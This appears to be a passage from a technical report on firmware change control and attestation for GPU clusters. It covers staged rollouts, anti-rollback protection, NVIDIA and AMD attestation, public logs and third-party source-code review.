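The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC's standards in the US, approved a new version, *CIP-010-5*, in March 2026. FERC's order took effect on 26 May 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). The new version takes effect on 1 July 2028, the start of the first calendar quarter at least 24 months after that date. NERC's *CIP-010-5* no longer requires an explicit baseline, because virtual machines move between servers and have no fixed configuration. Companies will instead have to authorise any change that alters how a security control behaves, and NERC gives firmware updates as an example. They must then verify that the change did no harm,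 and a record that they reversed a bad change counts as evidence.

A GPU operator has good reason to keep the older kind of baseline. An update that lowered the maximum clock speed by 10% would significantly reduce capacity without changing any security control, so an operator that followed only the new wording might not review it.

The new standards also include an exception that can exempt closed firmware. Some requirements apply only "per system capability", and NERC's example of an incapable system is a firmware-based "black box" device. FERC accepted the exception in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) but objected that companies could grant it to themselves with little oversight. It ordered NERC to set clear criteria, make companies report each use and the protection they put in place instead, and send FERC an annual summary.

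GPU operators could keep the same kind of list. On an Ampere GPU, for example, the operator cannot read the protected power data that the VBIOS sets up. The entry would record which check the operator cannot do, why, and what to do instead, which is to measure power draw after every VBIOS update.

### Patching in factories and upgrades in telephone networks

The main guidance on patching industrial control systems is technical report 62443-2-3 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2015). It is still current, and Standards Australia adopted it unchanged as *SA TR IEC 62443.2.3:2025* (2025). Under the report, the supplier prepares information about each patch, and the equipment owner deploys and installs the patch. The report also recommends a standard format for exchanging patch information and includes a file format in an annex.

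If every vendor used the same format to list the GPU models, VBIOS versions and drivers that an update works with, an operator's software could compare the list with the baseline and flag conflicts. Much of NVIDIA's compatibility information is currently in the prose of its release notes, so an engineer has to read them.

Telephone companies upgrade in stages because one faulty version could cut off service to a whole country. A company typically tries new software in a laboratory, then at one live site, and moves on to larger areas only after watching it for days or weeks. Its engineers work at night, following a written procedure that includes rollback steps and a deadline for deciding whether to use them. Many routers keep the old version in storage while the new one runs. Some also undo a configuration change automatically unless an engineer confirms it within a few minutes, which restores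 access if the change accidentally cut off the engineer's own connection.

Reversing a bad change does not always restore service immediately. On 22 February 2024, AT&T added misconfigured equipment to its US mobile network without the peer review that its own procedures required. It reversed the change in about two hours, but full service took at least 12 hours to return, partly because so many phones tried to reconnect at once. The US Federal Communications Commission found that the outage blocked more than 92 million calls. GPU clusters have a similar problem on a smaller scale, because a crashed training job has to restart from its last saved state even after the operator restores the old firmware.

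### What to record and how to read it

The commands below are for NVIDIA equipment. On a DGX B300, the successor to the DGX B200, one request to the BMC returns a list of firmware. The example list in NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* has 66 entries.

| Item to record | How to read it | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| VBIOS | `nvidia-smi -q` | GPU tray package |
| GSP firmware | `nvidia-smi -q`, or the GPU's information file under `/proc/driver/nvidia/gpus/` | Driver package |
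| BMC, system BIOS, external roots of trust, PCIe switches, power supplies | Redfish firmware inventory, or `nvfwupd show_version` | Motherboard and component packages |
| Firmware of the switches between GPUs | Redfish inventory on eight-GPU servers; the switch's own operating system on GB200 racks | GPU tray package; switch operating system |
| Network card firmware | `mlxfwmanager` | Its own firmware file |
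| Power caps, clock limits, smoothing presets, MIG | `nvidia-smi` or Redfish | A command, sometimes followed by a restart |
| BIOS settings, both current and pending | Redfish | A command, then a power cycle |

The operator should also record each board's serial number, since a replacement board may arrive with different firmware. NERC exempts a like-for-like replacement from a new security assessment only if its configuration matches an existing baseline.

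A list of installed versions becomes a baseline only when the operator approves it. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service, for example, can display firmware and driver versions and check machines for known vulnerabilities, but the operator still has to decide which versions to accept. The version readings come from the device or its driver, so altered firmware could report a false version. Detecting this requires the cryptographic checks in the next section.

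GSP firmware is the most likely gap in the record because it comes with the driver, which an operating system can update automatically. The operator should turn off automatic driver updates and require the same approval for every driver as for a VBIOS. Where tenants supply the driver, the baseline can only list a range of acceptable versions.

### Apply the update in stages

NVIDIA's packaging limits how finely an operator can approve updates. On the DGX B300, the operator can update the BMC, the BIOS or a power supply separately, but has to target the whole GPU tray to update anything on it. The operator should treat the contents of the GPU tray package as a single change, even if it wants only a new VBIOS.

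Updates also take machines out of service. *Version 25.12.2*, NVIDIA's release notes for the DGX H100 and H200, lists 27 minutes for the BMC update, about 12 for the GPU tray, and 18 for one small logic chip on the motherboard. Running all the listed updates one after another would take more than an hour and a half, though NVIDIA's tool can run some in parallel.

For a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, a change could go through these steps:

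1. An engineer compares the new versions with the baseline and writes down what each file changes, what it depends on and how to go back.
2. The engineer checks the source and integrity of the files. A file name that ends in "prod-signed" proves nothing, because anyone can rename a file.
3. Someone else approves a trial on one spare server. The team measures speed, power and temperature before and after, and sets each power cap again to see whether the GPU still obeys it.
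4. The team practises going back on that server.
5. The update goes to 40 GPUs, then 400, then 2,000, then the rest, with a fresh approval at each stage.
6. A script reads every version again and updates the baseline.

Practising the return in step 4 matters because the operator can lose some ways of going back to the old firmware. After new firmware has started successfully on a DGX B300, the operator can send a command that copies it to a second storage partition. Until then, the second partition presumably still holds the old version, like the spare copy in a telephone company's router. If the server allows the copy to be delayed, the operator should delay it until the trial is over.

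### How many GPUs a trial needs

Suppose GPUs with the current firmware fail once per 50,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour. With the new version they fail once per 10,000. The operator tries the new version on 40 GPUs for 72 hours, which is 2,880 GPU-hours. The expected number of failures is

m = GPU-hours × failure rate,

or 0.06 at the old rate and 0.29 at the new one. Either way, the most likely result is no failures at all. If failures are independent of one another, the chance of seeing none is e^(−m), which is 94% at the old rate and 75% at the new one. A clean trial therefore tells the operator very little, even though the new version is five times worse.

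| Trial lasting 72 hours | Expected failures, old rate | Expected failures, new rate | Chance that the worse firmware shows no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 GPUs | 0.06 | 0.29 | 75% |
| 417 GPUs | 0.6 | 3 | 5% |
| 1,280 GPUs | 1.8 | 9.2 | 0.01% |

The operator needs 30,000 GPU-hours, or about 417 GPUs for 72 hours, to expect three failures at the higher rate. The worse firmware would then complete the trial without a failure only 5% of the time. But GPUs with good firmware also fail occasionally, so an operator that rejected an update after a single failure would reject 45% of good updates.

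With 1,280 GPUs, the operator can reject the update if it sees five or more failures. It would then wrongly accept the worse version about 5% of the time and wrongly reject a good one about 4% of the time. Few operators can spare 1,280 GPUs for a trial, so the later stages of the rollout have to serve as trials too. A stage with 2,000 GPUs in ordinary use collects the same number of GPU-hours in less than two days.

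Skipping the stages would raise failures across 10,000 GPUs from about 5 a day to 24. A training job that used all of them would stop about once an hour instead of once every five hours.

The small trial is still worth running, because speed and power are much easier to measure than rare failures. If chance alone changes each GPU's measured speed by 5% (one standard deviation) between the tests before and after the update, the average change over 40 GPUs will vary by only 5% / √40, or about 0.8%, so a real slowdown of 2% would probably be visible. The operator should run the same jobs at the same time on 40 other GPUs with the old firmware, because a slowdown caused by a hot week could otherwise be blamed on the update.

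The calculation assumes that failures are independent and equally likely at any hour. But eight GPUs in one server share a BMC and power supplies, so one fault can take out all eight, and the operator should count that as one event. Some faults also appear only after a long time. Operators of B200 servers have publicly reported that nvidia-smi hung after about 66 days without a restart. A 72-hour trial would have missed this fault regardless of how many GPUs it used. The operator might catch such faults by installing each update early on a few machines and running them without restarts.

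### Anti-rollback protection

An attacker can install an old firmware version with a known flaw and still pass the signature check, because the vendor signed that version too. Anti-rollback protection prevents this. The vendor gives each firmware image a security number, and the device stores the lowest number it will accept. After a serious fix, the vendor raises the number in the new image. Once the device raises its stored minimum to match, it rejects every image with a lower number. Many chips store the minimum in fuses that cannot be restored once blown, so not even the vendor can lower it.

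Blocking downgrades causes problems for an operator that needs to return to an earlier version. Suppose version 12 fixes a security flaw but makes GPUs crash when they run one tenant's program. Version 11 would stop the crashes, but GPUs updated to version 12 can't go back to it. The operator can wait for version 13, ask the tenant to change the program, or move the tenant to servers that still have version 11, if it has kept any. Those servers still have the security flaw, so they should run only trusted work in the meantime.

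Not every refusal to install an older version is of this kind.

| Obstacle | Example | Can the operator get past it? |
|---|---|---|
| The update software accepts only newer versions | DGX B300 | Yes, by setting an option called `ForceUpdate` |
| The vendor does not support the downgrade | GPU tray firmware on Hopper systems with confidential computing, from 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 | Perhaps, but without the vendor's help if it fails |
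| The device itself refuses the old image | A minimum version stored in fuses | No |

`ForceUpdate` is a stored setting, so it belongs in the baseline. If an engineer turns it on for one repair and forgets to turn it off, the next person with a BMC account can install an old version without overriding anything. Rolling back firmware is more direct on AMD's MI200, an older series of accelerators, because AMD's update tool can restore a version the operator chooses (AMD, 2025). An operator should still ask AMD whether any version raises the minimum version that can be installed afterward.

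A vendor could reduce this drawback by letting operators install an update without immediately losing the ability to roll back. The device would run the new version for some weeks while still accepting the old one, and the operator would then send a command to raise the minimum version. During those weeks an attacker could still reinstall the old version and exploit its flaw, but the operator could choose how long to wait for each group of servers. Until vendors offer this, the operator should ask before every update whether it raises the minimum version, and record the answer in the change request.

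### Thin release notes and urgent fixes

Anyone who approves a firmware change needs to know what it does. In July 2026, NVIDIA described two of the changes to the BMC firmware of the DGX H100 and H200 as "Enhanced BMC performance" and "Improved BMC stability". Four months earlier, NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2* had also listed improved BMC performance and stability. An engineer cannot tell from these descriptions whether to test the fans, the network connection or the power caps, and so has to test all of them or none.

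A driver's release notes can leave out security fixes. For version 570.195.03, from autumn 2025, NVIDIA (2025) listed a single fixed issue, which concerned the colour format of certain images. An operator that trains language models could reasonably have put that update off for months. But the same version also fixed a series of security flaws, according to an advisory from ADGM, a financial centre in Abu Dhabi. One of the flaws fixed around that time let a program keep using memory it had already freed, which might allow an attacker to run their own code, according to Tenable's *NVIDIA Linux GPU Display Driver (October 2025)* (2025). NVIDIA publishes security bulletins separately from its release notes, so the person who approves changes has to read both.

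Security fixes also leave less time for testing. Nobody had reported attacks when the October 2025 fixes came out, but heise online's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed* advised administrators not to wait too long. A full rollout with a three-day trial and several stages could take two weeks, during which attackers can compare the old and new drivers to find the flaw.

The operator should decide in advance who may approve an urgent change and what the shortest acceptable test is. That might be two hours on one server, followed by stages of a few hours each. Servers where strangers can run programs should be updated first, because attackers can reach a driver flaw most easily there. The remaining tests can follow the installation. NVIDIA made such a change easier to approve in October 2025 by fixing three driver series at once (535, 570 and 580), so an operator on 570 could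 install the fix without also taking everything new in 580.

### A fault in the R580 drivers

The 580 series (R580) also had a fault. In its April 2026 notes for version 580.159.03, NVIDIA (2026) described an "interrupt storm" on some systems. An interrupt is a signal from a device that makes a processor pause its work to respond, and in a storm the signals arrive so fast that the processor has little time for anything else. The interrupts in this case came from an error check on data. NVIDIA wrote that the R580 driver seemed to handle them incorrectly because the resource manager lacked the privileges to reset them.

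NVIDIA had been releasing R580 drivers since at least August 2025, so some operators may have run the faulty code for months. They could not have fixed it themselves, because only NVIDIA can sign code that runs with more privileges.

NVIDIA addressed this by disabling the interrupt in the PMU, the GPU's power management controller. A driver release can therefore change how the PMU behaves, so power draw is worth measuring again after driver updates as well as VBIOS updates. It is unclear from the notes whether the GPU still reports the underlying data errors in some other way, so an operator that relies on error counts to find failing hardware should ask NVIDIA.

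In August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) reported fixing another fault in the same series, a rare problem on Blackwell GPUs in which a job or a monitoring tool could make the driver stop responding. The only remedy was to update the driver. The error code was Xid 119. A user's log in *Xid 119 GSP Timeout on RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell (575.64.3) under Load* shows that this error is a timeout, reported after the driver had waited 45 seconds for a response from the GSP. That user had to restart the whole machine each time. A script that reads versions and settings from every GPU adds monitoring traffic, so it needs testing before it runs across a cluster.

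### Versions that must move together

An approval for one file is often an approval for several, because many versions work only in combination.

| Change | What has to match | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 570.195.03 or 580.159.03 on some Hopper GPUs | VBIOS 96.00.68.00 or newer | The driver does not start the GPU |
| Driver 580.159.03 | Version 4.3 or newer of DCGM, NVIDIA's monitoring software | The two are incompatible |
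| Package for GPU links in the 570 series | Several supporting packages from the same series | Mismatched versions, which the operator has to downgrade by hand |
| Recent firmware for NVIDIA network cards | A 2023 Microsoft certificate in the BIOS and operating system | Secure Boot may reject the card's start-up code |

The mismatch in the third row came from the installer. NVIDIA's *Version 570.211.01(Linux)* (2026) warns that installing the 570 package can bring in supporting packages from the 575 series, and tells users to check and align the versions themselves. An operator that approved "570" could end up with a mixture that nobody had tested. The approval should list the exact version of every package, and the script in the last step of the rollout should compare the installed versions with that list.

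Order can matter as well. NVIDIA prescribes a sequence of six updates for the switch trays in GB200 racks, starting with the BMC and ending with the switch's operating system. That operating system includes the switch chip's firmware, so here too, updating the software also updates firmware.

Rolling back an update may require reversing the installation order. On the affected Hopper GPUs, the operator has to install the new VBIOS before the new driver. To restore both old versions, it has to remove the new driver first, because that driver will not start the GPU with the old VBIOS. If the new VBIOS has raised the minimum version, the operator can roll back only the driver, so it should test the old driver with the new VBIOS before starting the update.

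## Verify which firmware is running

A successful attestation proves less than many operators assume, but it does make it much harder for altered firmware to report a false version, because the device must sign its report with a key that only genuine hardware holds.

### One attestation of an H100

Many data-centre devices attest through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from DMTF, the industry group that also publishes Redfish. A requester asks for certificates and measurements, and the device, called the responder, returns them. A measurement is usually a hash, the kind of short fingerprint that a signature protects. SPDM fixes the message format and sorts measurements into broad types, such as changeable firmware and hardware configuration, but each vendor decides what to measure.

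On the H100, the requester is part of NVIDIA's kernel driver and the responder runs on the GSP, according to Gu and colleagues, who intercepted the certificates and reports on their test server. The program that judges the result is the verifier. An attestation goes through these steps:

1. The verifier generates a random 256-bit number, the nonce. Nobody can predict it, so a report that contains it must be new.
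2. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates, each of which vouches for a key.
3. It replaces the last certificate in the chain with its own stored copy and checks the signatures.
4. It asks an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
5. It requests the attestation report. The GPU returns 64 measurement records, a block of data that identifies the driver and VBIOS versions, and a signature.
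6. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce.
7. It downloads two files of reference values from NVIDIA, one for the firmware that comes with the driver and one for the VBIOS. Each file has its own signature and certificates, which the verifier also checks.
8. It compares the records with the reference values. A single mismatch fails the whole attestation. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to a "ready" state and send it confidential work.

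| Certificate | What it vouches for | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The key that signs this GPU's reports | GPU |
| Device identity | This particular chip | GPU |
| Provisioner | NVIDIA's authority for identifying chips | Driver |
| Model | Presumably the GPU model | Driver |
| Root | NVIDIA itself | Driver, but the verifier uses its own copy |

The driver supplies three of the five certificates, so without the replacement in step 3, a compromised driver could present a complete false chain ending in its own root certificate.

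The verifier may not compare all 64 records. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* shows that a reference file marks each entry as active or inactive, and that the driver and VBIOS files cannot both have an active entry for the same record. An operator can count the active entries in the files for its driver and VBIOS versions to see how many records affect the verdict.

This procedure was designed for confidential computing, where the verifier runs inside the tenant's virtual machine. Under passthrough, the tenant therefore collects the report, not the operator. The operator can send the tenant a nonce and ask for the signed report, since the tenant cannot alter the report without breaking the signature. But the tenant could forward a report from a different GPU that would pass verification, so the operator should record every GPU's identity on arrival and match the identity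 in the certificate against that inventory.

### A signing key that depends on the firmware

NVIDIA burns a unique secret into fuses in each GPU during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to produce the attestation key. In outline,

k = f(s, m),

where s is the secret, m stands for the firmware measurements, k is the private key that signs reports, and f is a function that nobody can run backwards. Someone who learned k could not work out s.

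If an attacker found a way to start altered firmware, the measurements would change, and so would the key. The altered firmware could not sign with the genuine version's key, because it would never have access to s. The chip's permanent identity key might still certify the new key, but the certificate contains an identifier for the firmware, and the verifier checks that this identifier matches the report.

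An ordinary update can change the attestation key too, so an operator should recognise a GPU by its device identity certificate, which stays the same.

The measurements mostly describe the firmware as it was when the GPU loaded it. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the running resource manager can change its behavior without changing the hash of the loaded file. Physical attacks published in 2025 have also undermined some attestation schemes, so a valid signature is weaker evidence if an attacker could have had physical access to the machine.

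### The BMC, switches and network cards

A GPU's attestation does not cover the other devices in the server, many of which can attest separately. For example, NVIDIA lists five components that answer SPDM requests on each switch tray in its GB200 racks: the BMC, a reprogrammable logic chip, the start-up firmware of the tray's CPU, and two switch chips. An external root of trust measures each component's firmware and signs the result.

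Each component has two flash memories, and its root of trust measures both. The operator can therefore check the spare copy as well as the one in use, which is worth doing before rolling back to the spare.

The operator can collect these measurements over Redfish. The BMC relays them but cannot forge the other chips' signatures because it does not have their keys. In the switch's command-line tool, the nonce is optional. If the operator leaves it out, the BMC generates one, and a compromised BMC could then return an old report with a nonce from an earlier request, so the operator should always supply the nonce.

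SPDM does not cover everything on the tray. A separate security chip, the TPM, measures part of the CPU's start-up settings and the programs that start the switch's operating system. The operator has to collect those measurements through the switch's operating system because the BMC does not provide them. Nothing measures the CPU's other start-up settings.

Reference values for the trays correspond to NVIDIA's update packages. NVIDIA says the BMC package always includes firmware for the logic chip, and that the package's reference file covers both. If an operator updates only one of them, attestation can fail even though both firmware versions are genuine.

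Network cards give the operator more detail than GPUs do. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains what every record for its ConnectX-8 card means, and the operator can use several of these records to answer questions from the previous section.

| Record on a ConnectX-8 | What an operator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the network firmware | Whether the card runs the approved version |
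| Hashes of NVIDIA's and the server maker's configuration | Whether a configuration changed without new firmware |
| Security version number | How the installed firmware compares with the card's anti-rollback minimum |
| Minimum security version | Whether an update has blocked a return to older firmware |
| Status of debug tokens | Whether someone has enabled special debugging access since the last reset |

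NVIDIA's reference file omits the minimum security version, so a verifier that only looks for mismatches would ignore it. The operator itself has to read and record that value. For the older ConnectX-7, NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists only a format version and four firmware hashes in the reference file. An operator should check the list for each model before buying.

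### AMD's scheme and Caliptra

AMD's best-known attestation scheme, SEV-SNP, is for its server CPUs and protects a virtual machine from the host. The server that Gu and colleagues used had AMD processors with SEV-SNP. A security processor inside the CPU signs a report on the virtual machine's initial contents and the CPU's firmware versions. AMD certifies the signing key, just as NVIDIA certifies its GPUs.

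AMD derives the key from a secret in the chip and the firmware's security version numbers, whereas NVIDIA ties it to measurements of the firmware itself. With AMD's method, a CPU that has gone back to older firmware cannot produce the key for the newer version. But two firmware files with the same security version number lead to the same key, so the key alone does not distinguish them.

An SEV-SNP report does not cover accelerators, so an operator of AMD's Instinct accelerators should ask which models support SPDM, what each record measures, and where AMD publishes the reference values.

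Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched it in 2022 through the Open Compute Project. Anyone can read its hardware design and firmware, and outside reviewers have examined it. A chip maker builds the Caliptra block into a larger chip, such as a CPU or an accelerator. The block starts from fixed code and derives an identity from a secret in the chip's fuses. It then measures its own changeable firmware in stages and derives a new key at each stage. It can also store measurements of the larger chip's other firmware and sign them.

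Two features of Caliptra would give operators more control. Its firmware can carry a signature from the chip's owner as well as the vendor's. This is close to the two-signature arrangement suggested earlier for GPUs, but it applies only to the root of trust's own code. The owner can also add random data to the fuses, and Caliptra derives another identity from that data. Someone who copied the secret at the factory could not imitate this identity.

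Caliptra can measure closed firmware as easily as open firmware. An accelerator with a fully public root of trust could still run closed firmware for resource management and power management. The public root of trust would only give the operator better reason to believe the measurements of that firmware.

Caliptra's adoption in 2026 is harder to judge than support for the project. The founding companies have said they intend to use Caliptra in data-centre chips, but the Hopper GPUs and GB200 switch trays described here rely on other roots of trust. An operator therefore cannot assume that a chip contains Caliptra just because the chip's maker helped design Caliptra. The questions to ask before buying are whether the model has Caliptra, which version it has, whether the fixed code in the chip matches the published code, and whether the owner's signature is available to customers.

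### The modified driver that passed

A developer studying Hopper's confidential computing changed NVIDIA's kernel driver, compiled it and loaded it, but the "driver" measurements in the attestation report still matched NVIDIA's reference values. The developer had assumed that these measurements were hashes of the driver and asked about the discrepancy in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum.

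The answer was that "NVIDIA Attestation does not check the kernel driver directly." The driver runs on the CPU, where the GPU cannot measure it. The driver measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, including the GSP firmware. The GPU signs these measurements together with those of its VBIOS and fuses.

The result was correct but the name was misleading, because all the firmware on the developer's GPU was genuine and only the program on the CPU had changed. A changed driver can still do a lot of harm. It negotiates the keys that protect a tenant's data on the way to the GPU, and it passes on the readings that nvidia-smi displays. A server could therefore pass every GPU attestation check and still report false power readings.

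The developer concluded that CPU-side attestation would have to cover the driver. With SEV-SNP or Intel's equivalent, the attestation report can include the virtual machine's start-up software. Linux features such as dm-verity, which checks every block read from a disk against a known fingerprint, can then extend the protection to the driver file. Intel (2026) offers a combined check of the virtual machine and its GPUs for this purpose, and recommends it over checking the GPUs alone.

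The operator therefore needs two baseline entries for each approved driver. One is the reference file for the firmware inside the driver package. The other is a hash of the kernel driver, which the operator has to make and check itself.

### Power limits and other settings

GPU attestation is unlikely to cover the power cap. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference value service names six broad kinds of measured data: hardware configuration, firmware and VBIOS, the state of the hardware after initialisation, runtime states, code that the driver loads onto the GPU, and "signed opaque data". A power cap could count as a runtime state, but NVIDIA creates the reference values when it builds a driver or VBIOS, and it cannot know then whether an operator will choose 700 W or 900 W. If the verifier compared the cap with a reference value, most choices would fail. The same reasoning applies to clock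 limits and workload profiles.

The verdict doesn't cover power, clock speed or temperature either. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the verdict's 31 items for each GPU in the current version, including the driver version, whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is enabled.

Limits that NVIDIA builds into the VBIOS are a partial exception. If the slowdown temperature is stored in a measured part of the VBIOS, changing it would change a hash. The operator would learn that something had changed, but not the temperature itself. If NVIDIA made the change in an official release, the new hash would match the new reference file.

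An operator can test which settings attestation detects without NVIDIA's help. On a spare GPU, it collects a report, changes the power cap from 700 to 900 W, collects another report and compares the 64 records. It repeats this for a clock limit, a smoothing preset, memory error correction and MIG. It should also take two reports without changing anything, in case some records vary on their own. If changing a setting leaves every record unchanged, attestation does not detect that change, and the operator has to keep checking the setting with ordinary readings and an external power meter.

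This kind of experiment is the main way to learn what the GPU records mean, since NVIDIA's reference files give them generic names such as "Measurement_0" and "Measurement_1". NVIDIA publishes the meaning of each record for its network cards, so it could presumably do the same for GPUs without revealing how the firmware works.

### When genuine GPUs fail

The missing descriptions cause the most trouble when an attestation fails. *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot* (lripoll96, early 2026) reports failures on a rented H100 in Google's cloud. The signature and certificates gave no error, and only one of the 64 records was wrong, record 9, labelled "Firmware". Restarting the virtual machine did not help, but stopping it completely and starting it again did.

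The wrong value was identical in failures 11 days apart. This suggests a repeatable state of the GPU after a restart rather than random corruption, but it does not rule out an attack. The user asked NVIDIA what record 9 measures, because they could not judge how serious the failure was without knowing that.

In another case, NVIDIA's own repairs caused the failures. Technicians can permanently disable a faulty memory channel in some Hopper GPUs by programming fuses, then return the GPU to service. This repair changes the measured hardware configuration. According to NVIDIA, several 550-series drivers lacked matching reference values, so healthy GPUs failed the check. Driver 550.127.05 and later versions accept the repaired GPUs.

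When a GPU fails the test, the operator should save the failed report, since a restart may remove the evidence. The operator should then take the GPU out of use, cut its power completely, and test it again with a driver that NVIDIA lists as compatible. It is also worth recording the cause of each failure, because staff who see many harmless ones will start to ignore them.

### One company behind every check

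NVIDIA supplies everything that the verifier relies on.

| What the verifier relies on | Who supplies it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identity certificates | NVIDIA | A device with a wrongly issued certificate passes as a genuine GPU |
| Reference values | NVIDIA | Firmware that harms the operator passes because NVIDIA released it |
| Revocation status | NVIDIA | A flawed version keeps passing, or a version that the operator needs stops passing |

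An official update that lowered the maximum clock speed, for example, would pass attestation on every GPU, because NVIDIA would publish matching reference values. NVIDIA says attestation confirms that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". The checks support "authentic" and "unmodified", but they support "operating as intended" only if that means as NVIDIA intended.

Attestation can catch firmware that passes the signature check at start-up. If a thief stole the key that signs GPU firmware, GPUs would run the thief's firmware, but it would fail attestation because no reference file would match it, unless the thief could sign reference files too. Reference files have their own certificate chain, so NVIDIA can keep the two keys apart.

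Using another company's verifier may not reduce dependence on NVIDIA much. Intel's service checks the CPU's evidence but normally forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel's service issues no verdict. Intel also has a local GPU verifier, but it still needs reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA.

Revocation gives NVIDIA some influence over which versions operators run. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users that a revoked driver or VBIOS is no longer usable and they must switch to another version. The GPU does not shut down, but a tenant whose software requires successful attestation will not send it work, and the operator may lose the tenant.

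NVIDIA's reference service also collects the user's IP address and the GPU's unique identity during these checks, for purposes including security and troubleshooting. In 2025, NVIDIA announced that its attestation services would require an account key from 15 August, and that it would slow down requests without one. An operator that attests thousands of GPUs a day therefore needs an account with NVIDIA, the company whose firmware it is checking.

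There are good reasons for NVIDIA to play a large part in verification. Only NVIDIA can say which firmware it released, and it is usually the first to know that a version is dangerous. It also argues that keeping the reference values outside the customer's data centre protects those values from an attacker who has broken in. None of these reasons requires NVIDIA to also decide whether the firmware passes.

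### Local verification and an archive of reference values

The easiest improvement is to run the comparison locally. NVIDIA publishes a verifier that operators can read and run on their own machines. It shows them each mismatch, not just a pass or fail from a remote service. The verifier still contacts NVIDIA for reference values and revocation status, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*.

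Sites without an internet connection need local copies of both. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that stores them on the customer's premises but requires an agreement with NVIDIA. NVIDIA's current development kit can also read reference files from a local disk.

Stored revocation data goes out of date. An operator that refreshes it weekly could accept a withdrawn version for up to seven days, and an attacker who controlled the stored copy could stop it from being updated. One user, in *[Feature Request] Enclave key generation + OIDC discovery for NRAS*, asked NVIDIA to recommend a refresh interval after finding none in the documentation. A daily refresh, with an alarm if it fails, seems a reasonable starting point.

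Reference values are easier to store because they should not change after a release. An operator's own archive could work like this:

1. When the operator downloads a driver or VBIOS, it also downloads the matching reference file, checks the signature, and stores both with the date.
2. During the trial of the new version, it saves attestation reports from the test GPUs.
3. After the rollout, it compares every GPU with the saved reports as well as with NVIDIA's file.
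4. Once a month, it downloads the reference files again and looks for differences.

A match with the saved reports in step 3 shows that the GPU is running the same firmware the operator tested. For change control, this is more useful than a match with NVIDIA's file, which shows that NVIDIA released the firmware. Some records will differ between healthy GPUs, for example after a memory repair, so the operator needs reports from several GPUs to learn which records should be identical.

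The archive should be on a separate system with different administrators, which answers NVIDIA's point about break-ins. The stored files' certificates also expire. In Intel's sample output for two B200-class GPUs, the certificates for the driver and VBIOS reference files expire in December and October 2027, respectively. A verifier may reject the files after that, so the operator needs a dated record that the signatures were valid when it checked them.

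*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses small timing differences between individual cards to identify a GPU without the vendor's keys, and combines them with network evidence of the card's location. A tenant can run the test without special privileges. It could help show that a provider has swapped one card for another, but timing does not reveal which firmware image a card has loaded.

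### Public logs of firmware releases

An archive cannot show whether other customers received the same firmware. A vendor could sign a special version for one operator, perhaps under government pressure, and supply matching reference values so the operator's attestations would all pass.

Other products address this problem with public append-only logs. Web browsers check that the certificates of secure websites appear in such logs, so that a site's owner can discover a certificate that somebody else obtained for the site. Google logs the system images for its Pixel phones. Apple logs measurements of the software on its Private Cloud Compute servers, and an iPhone sends data only to servers whose software is in the log.

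A log of this kind arranges its entries in a tree. The log's operator hashes each entry, then keeps combining hashes in pairs until a single hash represents the whole log. Changing or deleting an old entry would change that final hash. To prove that a release is in the log, the log's operator supplies one hash for each level of the tree. For a log with a million entries, that is about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's log.

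With a log for accelerator firmware, an operator would accept an image only if it came with such a proof. The vendor could still make a special version for one customer, but it would have to publish that version's hash publicly. Outsiders would need to watch the log and compare the final hashes they see, since a dishonest log operator might otherwise show different logs to different customers.

An IETF wiki page from April 2025 described how a single request to NVIDIA's reference service returned a list of all available reference files, covering GPU drivers, VBIOS versions, switches and network cards. NVIDIA can edit that list, so it is not an append-only log. But several operators could each download the list and the files every day, publish a hash of what they received, and investigate any difference. They would need to leave out of the hash any details that vary with each request, such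 as the request's identification number.

If NVIDIA gave every customer the same update with an unwanted restriction, a shared log would not reveal the restriction, because all the hashes would match. To find it, somebody would have to read the code or test what it does.

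## Have closed firmware reviewed by people who can read its source

A vendor can keep its source code from competitors and still show it to a few outsiders who have promised to keep it secret. The British government arranged this for telephone equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and data-centre companies later set up a programme for firmware called S.A.F.E. The mobile phone industry's schemes, NESAS and SCAS, instead check how a vendor works and test its products. American nuclear plants use commercial-grade dedication, in which the buyer gathers its own evidence about equipment made for ordinary industry.

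| Arrangement | Who reads the source code | Who pays | What becomes public | Link between the reviewed code and the installed program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei evaluation centre | The centre's security-cleared staff | Huawei | Annual reports by an oversight board, up to 2021 | Binary equivalence, for some products |
| NESAS and SCAS | Normally nobody outside the vendor | Vendor | A summary of the audit | None to the source; the tests apply to a named product version |
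| Commercial-grade dedication | Sometimes the buyer's engineers, at the supplier's office | Buyer | Usually nothing | The buyer records the version it accepted |
| S.A.F.E. | A security company from an approved list | Usually the vendor | A short report, if the vendor agrees | A hash of the firmware |

### The centre that read Huawei's code

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Huawei owned and funded it, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had the final say over what its staff examined. The staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, which typically took six months to get. Huawei's head office inspected the centre's newer building and approved it for storing all of the company's source code, so fear of leaks need not rule out a review.

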